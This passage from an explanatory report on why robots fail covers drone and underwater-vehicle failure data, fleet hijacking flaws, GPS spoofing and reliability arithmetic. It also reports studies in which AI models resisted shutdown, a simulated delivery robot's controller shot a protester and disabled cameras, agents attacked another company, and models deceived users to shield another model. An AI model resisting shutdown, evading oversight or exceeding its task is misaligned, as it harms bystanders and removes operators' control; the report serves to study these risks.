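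The cause is less clear. The Navy said it had found a software anomaly that "allowed the aircraft not to follow its preprogrammed flight procedures". That puts the fault in how the helicopter responded to the lost link, whereas Engadget blamed a software flaw for the loss of contact. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that "an unfortunate user action" had played a part. The Navy's wording fits a skipped step better than a wrong home position, since a helicopter heading for the wrong base would still have been following its procedures, but the Navy did not specify the step in that statement.

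The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station. This suggests that the helicopter's own radio was still working and that the original break was on the ground. The second station worked because it did not depend on the routine that had failed.

The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but the routine runs only when a link fails. To estimate how reliably it works, we need to know how many Fire Scouts had lost contact and how many of those came back.

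The Navy grounded the helicopters and wrote a software correction for the known anomaly. It planned to resume flights on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, instead of Webster Field, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). The move meant that another runaway would not start near the capital.

### How often an underwater robot ends its mission early

The Fire Scout is one incident, and people remember it because of where the helicopter went. Thierauf and Scheutz come closer to giving a rate. They studied Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses to survey the deep sea, usually for 12 to 24 hours at a time. Their data cover about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 kilometres, from Sentry's 300th deployment to its 750th, in 2024.

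After each dive, Sentry's operators write a short account of what they planned and what happened. Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, read these accounts and answer set questions, such as whether the mission had succeeded and what had caused any failure. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. This procedure would not have caught cases where both models made the same mistake.

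The classification has three parts:

| Part | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Where the failure came from | Hardware, software, environment, human error |
| Condition | When it occurred and what it was connected with | Constant or intermittent; before, during or after some state; caused by that state or only correlated with it |
| Effect | What it did to the mission | Abortive (the mission ended), deviative (the robot departed from the expected behaviour), degradative (the robot's condition worsened without a visible change in behaviour) |

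The condition matters because it can change which repair is needed. If a sensor always fails halfway through a dive, water pressure may have flooded it, or someone may have set it to switch off after a certain time. Both failures would correlate with depth, but depth would cause only the first.

Sentry's 510th dive illustrates a deviative effect. The operators had attached a methane sensor to one side of the vehicle, and the sensor's drag made steering difficult above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry completed the survey at all the planned heights, but its tracks wandered considerably. The operators limited Sentry's speed on later dives.

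Of the 445 Sentry deployments that Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed, 253 (56.9%) had no issues. In another 168 (37.8%), something departed from the plan but Sentry completed its mission. The remaining 24 dives (5.4%) ended early. Over 5,400 hours, that is roughly one aborted mission every 225 hours.

Hardware failures were the most common, but no single cause accounted for a majority. The software failures included duplicate processes that kept critical sensor data from the navigation system. The human errors included survey points that did not match the places the scientists wanted to study. A robot given the wrong points still goes where its operators sent it, so it hasn't left its post in the sense used here, but the scientists get no data from the right place.

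The 5.4% can include dives that the operators cut short, which would be valid orders, so it is not a desertion rate. The 168 completed missions with deviations probably include some in which the robot left its assigned path for a while, but the study counts any departure from the plan, including changes that people made because of weather or lack of time.

Sentry is also a single vehicle, with a specialist crew who prepare it before every dive. Thierauf and Scheutz argue that their categories apply to other robots, which seems reasonable, but the percentages may not. Other robots probably also run into problems much more often than they end missions early. Something went wrong on 43% of Sentry's dives, but only 5% ended early, and Sentry's software or its operators often resolved the problem in time. A robot that nobody can reach would have to rely on its software alone.

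### Erbai and the robots that went "home"

In the autumn of 2024, millions of people watched a video in which one robot seemed to talk others into leaving work. The security footage, which Deccan Herald dates to 26 August, shows a darkened exhibition hall in Shanghai. A small white robot called Erbai rolls up to several larger ones parked by a wall and asks whether they are working overtime. One replies that they never get off work and that it has no home. Erbai invites it home, and the larger robot follows.

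The 53-second clip appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, on 9 November, according to SAYS's *You Working Overtime?*. According to Gulf News' *Caught on video*, only two robots followed at first. Erbai then commanded "Go home", and the others joined, making about a dozen in all. Most of them had not taken part in any conversation before they left, which is a reason to doubt that they were persuaded.

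Erbai's developer, Mao Feifei, gave a simpler explanation. He said he had programmed the robots to recognise the hall's exit as "home" and go there on the command "go home", according to The Star's *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears* (2024). Hai Wei, a colleague at his company, Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology, said that a human developer had told Erbai to bring the robots "home" and that generative AI had produced the conversation without rehearsal. Gulf News names a different Hangzhou company, Unitree, as Erbai's maker, probably by mistake, since Mao is the legal representative of Hangzhou Erbai.

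The Shanghai company that owned the larger robots confirmed the incident. It said Erbai had gained access to the robots' internal operating protocol and the associated permissions, Deccan Herald reported. Some outlets described this as a break-in but disagreed about which company had said so. The Kashmir Monitor reported that a spokesperson for the Hangzhou company said Erbai exploited a "security loophole", while ISH News' *China* attributed a similar claim to the Shanghai company.

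In other accounts, Erbai did not need to break in. In King of Computer Media's *China's AI robot "Er Bai" actually led a great escape* (2024), the video's creator says that she gave Erbai the order and had arranged with the Shanghai company for the robot to receive the protocol and permissions. Future Timeline's *Robot persuades other robots to "go home"* (2024) also reports that Erbai had been granted access. Gulf News gives a version in between, in which the Shanghai company agreed to have its robots abducted but did not expect Erbai to be able to get into their protocols.

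Prior permission is the more likely explanation. It fits Mao's statement that he had programmed the destination, which would have been difficult without access to the larger robots. His company also had little reason to invent a detail that made Erbai look less impressive, since it was planning to sell the robot for about 5,000 yuan (US$690). The evidence is still thin. The Vietnamese site Soha, in *Robot tí hon "dụ" 12 robot lớn bỏ trốn*, reports that the fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm the story.

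The claim in several reports that the robots left the showroom is also doubtful. King of Computer Media says the main door was not connected to the network, so Erbai could not lead them through it. Future Timeline likewise says the set-up made escape impossible.

The order, the permission and the destination all seem to have been arranged in advance, though the wording of the conversation may have been improvised. The larger robots did not desert in the sense used here, because their owner had agreed to the test. But the same mechanism could work without an owner's consent. If the robots responded to the spoken phrase without verifying the speaker, a recording of "go home" played through a loudspeaker might have made them leave too. If they responded to a network message, any device with the same permissions could have sent it.

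### How a robot can check an order

Authentication means checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, commonly with a digital signature. The operator's equipment combines the command with a secret key to produce a short code, and the robot checks the code with a matching public key. An outsider without the secret key cannot produce a valid code, and changing the command from "stay" to "leave" makes the old code invalid.

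An outsider could record a genuine order to leave and send it again the next night, so a valid signature alone is not enough. Designers include a time or serial number in each command, and the robot rejects any command that is old or repeated. They can also restrict what each person may order. A guard on shift might be able to pause a patrol robot, while only the security firm's control room could send it off the site.

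Authentication does not establish that an order is sensible. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in 2016, a robot smashed a piece of glass and injured a visitor after its operator pressed "forward" instead of "reverse", The Star reported, citing the organiser. That command would have passed authentication, as would one from a burglar with a stolen password. Researchers have also prompted robots controlled by language models to take harmful actions.

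An outsider could also exploit the emergency stop, as Lin and colleagues noted of kill switches on military robots. But if using the stop requires proof of authority, a bystander can't stop a robot that has pinned someone to a wall. For most robots, it is better to let anyone stop them but only authorised people restart or redirect them, because an empty post usually leads to less harm than a robot that nobody nearby can stop.

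Without adequate checks, a robot may obey an outsider. In 2025, a security specialist known as BobDaHacker found flaws in robots made by the Chinese company Pudu Robotics, whose products carry food to tables and ride in lifts. Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025) reports that the flaws allowed outsiders to send the robots to any location and make them carry out arbitrary commands. An outsider could therefore have ordered a robot to leave its post, though this does not show that a criminal ever did.

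### False positions

An outsider can also make a robot leave its post without giving it an order. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. If someone transmits convincing imitations of those signals, the receiver calculates a false position, and the robot strays in the same way as the guard robot with the wet receiver. Authenticating commands would not prevent this, because the robot is still following its genuine order.

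The remedy is again to check the position against another source, preferably one the same outsider would struggle to fake, such as wheel sensors or a camera. Some satellite systems also authenticate their signals, which makes them harder to imitate.

A false position is especially dangerous when a robot has lost its radio link, because the operator cannot correct its course. An outsider can cause that loss by jamming the radio. If the robot then returns to base using only satellite navigation, it depends on a signal that the same outsider might be able to fake. Holding position is safer against this attack, provided the robot's other sensors can detect whether it is moving.

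### One weakness in many robots

Manufacturers build many copies of the same robot, so an outsider who finds a weakness in one may be able to use it on all of them. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed such a flaw in several Unitree models, including two four-legged robots and two humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots relied on secret keys built into their software. The keys had become public, so the robots could no longer distinguish an owner from a stranger.

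An attacker within radio range could take complete control. The researchers also said one compromised robot could find others nearby and take them over automatically. They first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in the meantime to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated networks.

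An attacker may not need to approach a robot. Robots in a fleet often share a login service, a platform that assigns tasks and a channel for software updates. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET considers these shared systems a greater concern than attacks on individual machines, because whoever controls one system may reach the whole fleet (interviewed by Md Nur in *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet*, 2026). His company sells security products, but the reasoning is sound. A false order sent through the task platform would reach every robot from the source it is designed to trust.

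A shared weakness undermines the benefit of having spares. If each of ten guard robots has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of leaving its post on a given night, the chance that all ten leave is one in 100 billion billion. If a single stolen password can send them all away, that chance is at least as high as the chance that someone steals and uses it, which is much harder to estimate.

An attack that moves only one robot can still leave many posts empty, because operators who discover it may have to take the rest out of service while they check which ones are affected. Installing a fix can also interrupt the work, and Janosik says that where safety is at stake, operators usually have to test updates and roll them out in stages instead of applying them to the whole fleet at once. In the meantime, they must either keep vulnerable robots at work or withdraw them before replacements are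 ready.

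## Would an AI controller turn against its operators without a fault or an attacker?

In laboratory tests, some AI models have prevented or delayed their own shutdown, although nothing was broken and no outsider had interfered. In one test, the model was steering a real robot. Researchers call this behavior shutdown resistance and disagree about its cause. It is much less serious than attacking an operator. The test that came closest to a robot going berserk was a simulation in which two models shot people after being ordered only to deliver a package.

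### How a language model steers a robot

A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Recent ones also take in images. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares such a model to a puppeteer that uses a robot as a tool, much as it might use a calculator.

Suppose a language model steers the guard robot in the warehouse yard. A program sends the model the instruction to patrol the fence, a list of the commands the robot accepts, and the latest camera picture. The model outputs a command, such as "forward two metres", and software on the robot converts it into motor currents that move the robot. The program then sends the model a new picture and a record of what has happened so far. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or somebody stops it.

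Language models control robots slowly. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives timings from a September 2026 test in which the company Robocurve let AI models steer a pair of robot arms. On one short task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically took 107 seconds, 15 calls to the model and 154 steps, or about one call every seven seconds and ten steps per call. A person could stand in front of the arms for several seconds before the model received a picture showing that person. A language model at this pace also could not keep a humanoid upright, so a separate, faster program on the robot has to handle balance.

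MolmoAct2, the third model in Robocurve's test, turns a picture and an instruction directly into movement and cannot reply in words, as ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* explains. Most robot intelligence still runs on the robot itself, in a model adapted to that type of machine. Isola considers robots controlled by language models far less capable than these dedicated systems. But he expects the language-model robots to spread faster, because the model runs in the cloud and an existing robot may need only a software update to connect to it.

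The commands on the list limit what a model can do. If they only move the wheels, the model can drive the robot out of the gate but cannot change its software. But many language models can also access a computer's files. If the robot's shutdown program is on the same computer, the model may be able to interfere with it.

### How training could turn a stop order into an obstacle

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on tasks that a program can score, such as maths problems and software repairs. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes the steps in its high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt that stops at an error message scores nothing, while one that gets around the error may succeed, so over many tasks the model gets better at working around whatever interrupts it.

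A shutdown also interrupts a task. If the training tasks rarely include shutdowns, or the scoring gives no credit for stopping on request, the model gets little practice in treating a stop order differently from an obstacle such as a missing file. It could then interfere with a shutdown even if it has no drive to survive. Researchers can test this hypothesis, because it predicts that the model won't resist shutdown once it has finished its task.

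An older argument doesn't depend on the details of training. A machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running, so machines with very different goals might all act to stay on. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a machine can have several goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on might help with one goal and still be worse overall.

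Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Suppose that someone will press a shutdown button with probability g if the machine leaves it alone, and with a lower probability f if the machine interferes. Let U be the value the machine assigns to what happens if it stays on, and P the value it assigns to being shut down. By interfering, it gains

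(g − f) × (U − P)

This is positive whenever U is greater than P, so the machine interferes. But Thornley assumes that the machine's preferences depend only on the results, not on whether it has tampered with the button. If tampering carries a penalty, k, the machine interferes only when the gain is larger than k. For example, a guard robot might score a finished patrol as 1 and an unfinished one as 0. If it could reduce the chance of shutdown from 100% to 40%, it would gain 0.6, so k would have to be at least 0.6 to deter it.

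Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog wants to eat it, but his request changes its preference. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's training produces machines like that, since the theorem doesn't establish it.

### A robot dog with a shutdown button

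Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a four-legged robot. The model could see through the robot's camera and issue movement commands, and the researchers told it to patrol a room. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action.

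When the model saw a person press the shutdown button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the physical robot's rate really differs from the simulated one.

The robot dog kept patrolling after a person tried to stop it, which is the opposite of deserting, and it did not go berserk. Continuing the patrol could still injure someone, for example if the person pressed the button because the robot was about to walk into a child.

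But the button relied on software that the model could reach, and it took effect only at the next action. An emergency stop in the engineering sense must work whatever the machine's other software is doing, and this one did not meet that requirement. So the result depends on the button's design as well as on the model.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The robot experiment followed earlier work by Palisade on models without a body. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had to request and solve simple maths problems one at a time. Partway through, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model got round the shutdown and answered further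 problems.

The models differed widely. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. In an earlier round of tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 3 never resisted. Grok 4 is the successor to Grok 3, so a manufacturer that updates a robot's AI controller cannot assume that the new version will stop as reliably as the old one.

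Wording also made a large difference. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message made clear that this applied even if the shutdown interfered with the task, and to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

The position of the instruction also made a difference. Developers can put it in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the standing rules for a job. The models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which Schlatter and colleagues found surprising. This is a problem for robots, because a rule that applies on every shift would naturally go in the system prompt. In the worst case, a model resisted in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, which is as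 high as the rates for models that had no such instruction.

### Conflicting instructions or a drive to survive?

Researchers at Google DeepMind think the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar maths test, mainly on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's. A model complied only if it responded to the warning by immediately requesting the next task, which triggered the shutdown. If it first tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, they counted that as non-compliance, although it is far from sabotage.

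| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 runs each) | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Clarified instruction: shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Clarified instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

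The training hypothesis predicts the result in the last row. A model with a strong drive to stay on should resist shutdown even after finishing its maths problems, but Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run with the clarified instructions and in every run where the shutdown came after the task.

Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation, although such reasoning does not always reliably show why a model acts. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This explanation fits the robot dog less well, because a person pressing a labelled button looks less like a maths puzzle, but the scene may still have seemed staged.

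An independent replication supports DeepMind's finding. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, a participant tested o4-mini with Palisade's code. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's instructions. This confirms the effect of the wording, but the project covered only one model and the same maths test, so it doesn't show that the wording would work on other models or tasks.

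DeepMind's clarified instructions gave shutdown priority and also told the model to keep requesting tasks. DeepMind added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Thorstad credits that instruction with much of the effect. But inaction cannot explain Palisade's results, because Palisade counted only trials in which a model successfully got around the shutdown.

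Conflicting instructions also do not easily explain all the resistance in Palisade's experiments. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, and DeepMind did not test Grok 4. The earlier round of tests gives some support to a survival drive. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again if shut down, resistance rose substantially in every model that received this warning. But the warning was so implausible that the models may have treated it as fiction.

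DeepMind's researchers do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they argue that small changes in wording affect the results so much that this test cannot measure it. The psychologist Peter Marshall compares the two findings in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* and considers the remaining resistance an open question. He also warns against likening the models to animals. A rabbit constantly digests food, repairs tissue and fights infection to stay alive, even when it isn't running from a fox. A model that interferes with a shutdown does nothing comparable the rest of the time.

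A reader who commented on DeepMind's post had a different objection, that the models may still reason that they can't finish a task if they are shut off, and clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. If so, developers would need a separate instruction for every harmful shortcut that might help with a task, and they can't foresee them all. The reply was that a model can reason this way about one task without any general tendency to preserve itself, and that this simpler explanation covers all the results. That would only partly reassure the operator of a guard robot, because a robot on patrol always has an unfinished task.

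### Does the evidence point to widespread resistance?

Thorstad thinks the evidence for widespread resistance is weak. He points out that the maths test involved no significant harm, that it was one study of one task, and that clearer instructions reduced the effect. He also argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

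Thorstad's argument about Grok 4 holds only if the models have a clear instruction in the right place. Without one, GPT-5 and o3 also resisted in most trials. The robot-dog experiment weakens the objection that only one task was tested, although it comes from the same organisation. Thorstad is also addressing a much larger question, whether AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop by switching the AI off. A guard robot that ignores an order to stop is a problem for a security firm even if it causes no such catastrophe.

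Conflicting instructions explain the resistance in the models DeepMind tested better than a drive to stay on does, because changing the instructions or the order of events removed it. For Grok 4 and the robot dog, the cause is still uncertain. The remedy depends on the cause. Operators can fix conflicting instructions by ranking them, but a drive to stay on would require different training or a stop control that the model cannot access.

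### Resistance from unrelated training data

Training data that appears unrelated to shutdown can also make a model resist it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for small datasets, typically about 150 questions and answers, that read like ordinary training material but induced one of eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown. They trained a small model on each dataset, used another model to judge its answers, and kept the dataset only if it made the behaviour more common than before.

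The search produced 6,575 datasets across the eight behaviours, and many also worked on other models, including larger ones. Machine-learning researchers read a sample of the datasets and tried to identify a behaviour that each one induced. They were right in only 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers searched for these datasets deliberately, so the results show that the effect is possible but not how often it happens by accident. They also judged what the models wrote, which is weaker evidence than a model interfering with a working shutdown mechanism. But training data can have accidental side effects. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic trained the model on it. So a robot manufacturer that trains a model on its own delivery records can't rule out such effects just by reading the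 records. It also has to test whether the model still stops on request after training.

### An armed delivery robot

None of the shutdown experiments involved violence. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, tested how models use force in a simulation. They gave each model control of a delivery robot with several tools, including a gun, and told it to deliver a package. In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In another, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone.

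*Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), a Romanian press report, gives more of the results. The experiment had 450 runs, and GPT-5.6 also shot the man attacking the worker in 13 of 30 runs. In a third scene, where someone was spraying graffiti on the walls, no model used violence, but in three runs GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, disabled the cameras and removed restrictions on its own movement, none of which the delivery required.

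Shooting a man who is beating someone could count as defending the victim, although Gemini had not tried all its other options, according to the press report. The protester was not endangering anyone and was only in the robot's way. If a real robot attacked such a person, it would be going berserk in the sense used here, with no broken part and no outsider's command. The protester case also resembles the shutdown tests, because in both a person was keeping the model from finishing a task.

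The simulation is a weak guide to how often this would happen with real robots. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 that it was in a simulation, it shot the worker's attacker in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 7 of 10 when they told it only to deliver the package. This counts against the idea that it fired because it thought the scene was a harmless game, but it may also have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. The difference between models is clearer, since three of the five never fired in the same scenes. A manufacturer's choice of model therefore affects the risk, as does giving a delivery robot a gun it doesn't need.

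An AI controller can also do harm by obeying. In Robocurve's test with real robot arms, researchers gave the models dangerous orders, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the tasks in 158 of 160 trials, not counting an order to stab a baby doll. Fable refused that order all 20 times, while ČT24 reports that Astra refused it only once. A burglar with a stolen password could therefore give such a robot harmful orders and expect it to attempt most of them.

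### Software agents that left their test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their assigned test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this report's terms, they left their post. The agents had no bodies, so the incident does not show that a robot would attack anyone. But a model that departs from its task as a software agent could also do so as an AI controller. If copies of it control a whole fleet, several robots could leave their posts for the same reason.

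Stopping software agents is also harder than stopping a robot. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single button can shut off AI, because powerful systems run on many computers at once. Companies are therefore experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and cut off their computing resources. A robot's motors and power supply are in one place, and a switch that disconnects them works wherever the model is running. That switch would have stopped the robot dog whether its controller was confused about its instructions or had a drive to stay on.

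However, the switch stops only one robot. If the model runs in the cloud, it can keep steering others until the operator cuts their connections too. Leaving that job to another AI model would be risky. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which language models defied orders to delete another model and deceived users about it. If a humanoid has to crouch before it loses power, the stop also needs software to control the crouch. Designers can put that software on a separate computer that the AI controller cannot change.

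## How do engineers calculate the chance from the parts?

Engineers seldom have enough complete robots, running for long enough, to count rare failures directly. They usually know more about the parts. A supplier may have records of how often its relays stick or its tilt sensors freeze. Engineers can combine such figures, according to how the parts depend on one another, to estimate how often the whole robot will stop working or injure someone. The figures for the guard robot here are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

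### From a failure rate to a finished shift

Suppose a guard robot has, on average, one work-stopping failure per 100 hours of operation. Its failure rate, λ, is then 0.01 per hour, about twice the rate at which the underwater robot Sentry ended its missions early.

To find the chance of finishing a shift of t hours, divide the shift into n short slices. The chance of a failure in one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through it is 1 − λt/n. The robot finishes the shift only if it gets through every slice:

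(1 − λt/n)ⁿ

As the slices get shorter, this approaches

R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t) is the chance that the robot is still working after t hours, and exp means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. For an 8-hour shift, exp(−0.08) is 0.92, so the robot has a 92% chance of finishing.

The mean time between failures is 1/λ, or 100 hours. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, 37% of such robots would run for 100 hours without a failure. The mean is therefore not a guaranteed life, though people sometimes read it that way.

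If the security firm needs ten of these robots, they run for a combined 80 hours per shift. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten finish is exp(−0.8), or 45%, so at least one post will be empty on more than half of nights. To raise the chance to 99%, the manufacturer would have to cut each robot's failure rate to about one per 8,000 hours.

The formula assumes that λ is constant, so a robot that has run for 5,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has run for five. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, gives two conditions for this assumption. Test runs before delivery must have weeded out all the parts with manufacturing defects, and the remaining parts must not have begun to wear out. A new model of humanoid may well fail the first condition, and an old robot with worn joints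 will fail the second.

When the failure rate changes, engineers add it up over time and use the total in place of λt. If rain doubles the guard robot's failure rate halfway through the shift, the total is 4 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.12, and the chance of finishing the shift drops to 89%. A parked robot can also develop faults, for instance when damp gets into a connector. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore average the working and idle rates, weighting each by the time the machine spends in that state.

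Software does not wear out, so a constant failure rate is harder to justify for it. A program fails in situations that its programmers handled wrongly. If those situations arise at random, a constant rate may still be a fair approximation. Trinh, Cürüklü and Ekström, of Mälardalen University in Sweden, use one to model failures in autonomous control systems.

### Parts in series and in parallel

Engineers say that parts are in series when the robot fails if any one of them fails. The robot survives only if every part does, so they multiply the survival probabilities, which is the same as adding the failure rates:

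exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)

Engineers can add the rates together even if the rates change over time, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001).

Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu, roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, applied this to robots on Mars in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*. They imagined two robots that must travel for six days and both be working at the end. Each robot consists of three modules, with a mean time to failure of 50,000 hours for the propulsion module, 40,000 for the computer and power supply, and 30,000 for the arm. The first two modules run for six hours on each day of travel. The arm stays idle, and the calculation assumes it cannot fail while idle.

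A robot's chance of surviving one day is exp(−6/50,000) × exp(−6/40,000), or 0.99973. For two robots over six days, that number multiplied by itself 12 times gives 0.99676, so the mission fails about once in 300 attempts. The roboticists wanted no more than one failure in 100,000, and compared three ways of getting there:

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99676 |
| Propulsion and computer modules that last 13.8 million hours on average | 0.99999 |
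| A third robot, with any two enough to complete the mission | 0.999992 |
| Two robots that can repair each other, with one spare module | 0.999994 |

The better modules would have to last about 300 times as long as the originals, which Stancliff and colleagues considered infeasible. They preferred the spare module to the spare robot, mainly because it costs less to fly to Mars. But they assumed that one spare could replace any of the three modules. A real team would need a spare of each type, which they acknowledged would greatly reduce the saving. In *Planning to Fail* (2005), the same three roboticists report a mission in which robots that could repair each other did better than robots that had parts ten times as reliable but couldn't make repairs.

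Spares help because they work in parallel, so the system fails only if all the parallel parts fail. If two guard robots cover one post and either is enough, the chance that both fail during a shift is 0.077 × 0.077, or 0.6%, compared with 7.7% for one robot. A firm with ten posts can share spares among them instead of doubling its fleet. If it runs 12 robots instead of ten, and any ten can cover the posts, its chance of having enough working robots at the end of the shift rises from 45% to 94%.

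Whether parts are in series or in parallel depends on what counts as a failure. *Purpose of Modelling*, from the engineering software company PTC, gives the example of a stereo with two speakers. The speakers are in series if failure means losing stereo sound, and in parallel if it means silence.

Suppose a robot has two stop circuits, either of which can cut the power. Adding the second circuit makes the robot less likely to injure someone, because both must break before it fails to stop in an emergency. It also makes the robot more likely to leave its post, because either circuit can stop it for no reason. If each circuit trips falsely once per 1,000 hours, the robot with two will have a false stop once per 500 hours.

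Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a pipe with a water supply and two valves. Water fails to arrive if the supply or either valve fails, but it arrives unwanted only if all three fail. Similarly, a fault in any of a robot's many essential parts can stop it from working. A robot with working safeguards will usually injure someone only if it makes a dangerous movement and every safeguard fails, so desertion should normally be much more common than going berserk.

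### What each part can do wrong

Before calculating anything, engineers need to know how each part can fail and what the robot will do as a result. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through the parts one by one and write this down. A few lines for the guard robot might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | What the robot does | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt sensor | Gives no reading | Sits down | Stops the work |
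| Tilt sensor | Sticks at one reading | Keeps pushing one way and may fall on someone | Dangerous |
| Satellite receiver | Gives a position 40 metres off | Walks out of the gate | Leaves the post, and dangerous near traffic |
| Emergency-stop relay | Opens by itself | Loses power | Stops the work, and dangerous if the robot falls on someone |
| Emergency-stop relay | Its contacts weld together | Nothing unusual until someone presses the button | Dangerous and hidden |

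Engineers can get a considerably different answer if they separate the ways a part can fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers working in parallel, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the analyst assumes that any amplifier failure disables the system, the system's chance of failing is 2 in 1,000. But 90% of an amplifier's failures only interrupt its own signal, and the other amplifier can take over. If only the remaining 10% disable the system, the system's chance of failing from a single fault is 2 in 10,000.

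FMEA deals with one fault at a time, so it can miss faults that are dangerous only in combination. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that it can turn into filling out forms. A list of broken parts leaves out many of the reasons robots stop. The Robot Report, a trade publication, attributes about 20% of downtime in factory robot cells to the robot itself, and only about a quarter of those problems to a broken part such as a gear or bearing. The analysis also has to cover programs, wiring, the surroundings and the people who work there.

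The welded relay also needs a different calculation, because nobody notices the failure when it happens. If failures are rare and someone tests the stop every T hours, a failed relay goes unnoticed for half that time on average. The chance that the stop is out of order when someone needs it is therefore about

q = ½ × λ × T

If the relay welds once per 50,000 hours and the firm tests it every 1,000 hours, q is 1 in 100. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year runs about 100 hours a week, so testing the stop weekly would reduce q to 1 in 1,000 with the same relay.

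### A fault tree for going berserk

A fault tree, which can represent combinations of failures that FMEA misses, starts from the event that engineers want to prevent and works backwards to its causes. At each step, the analyst lists the possible immediate causes of an event and joins them with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce it, or an AND gate if all of them are needed.

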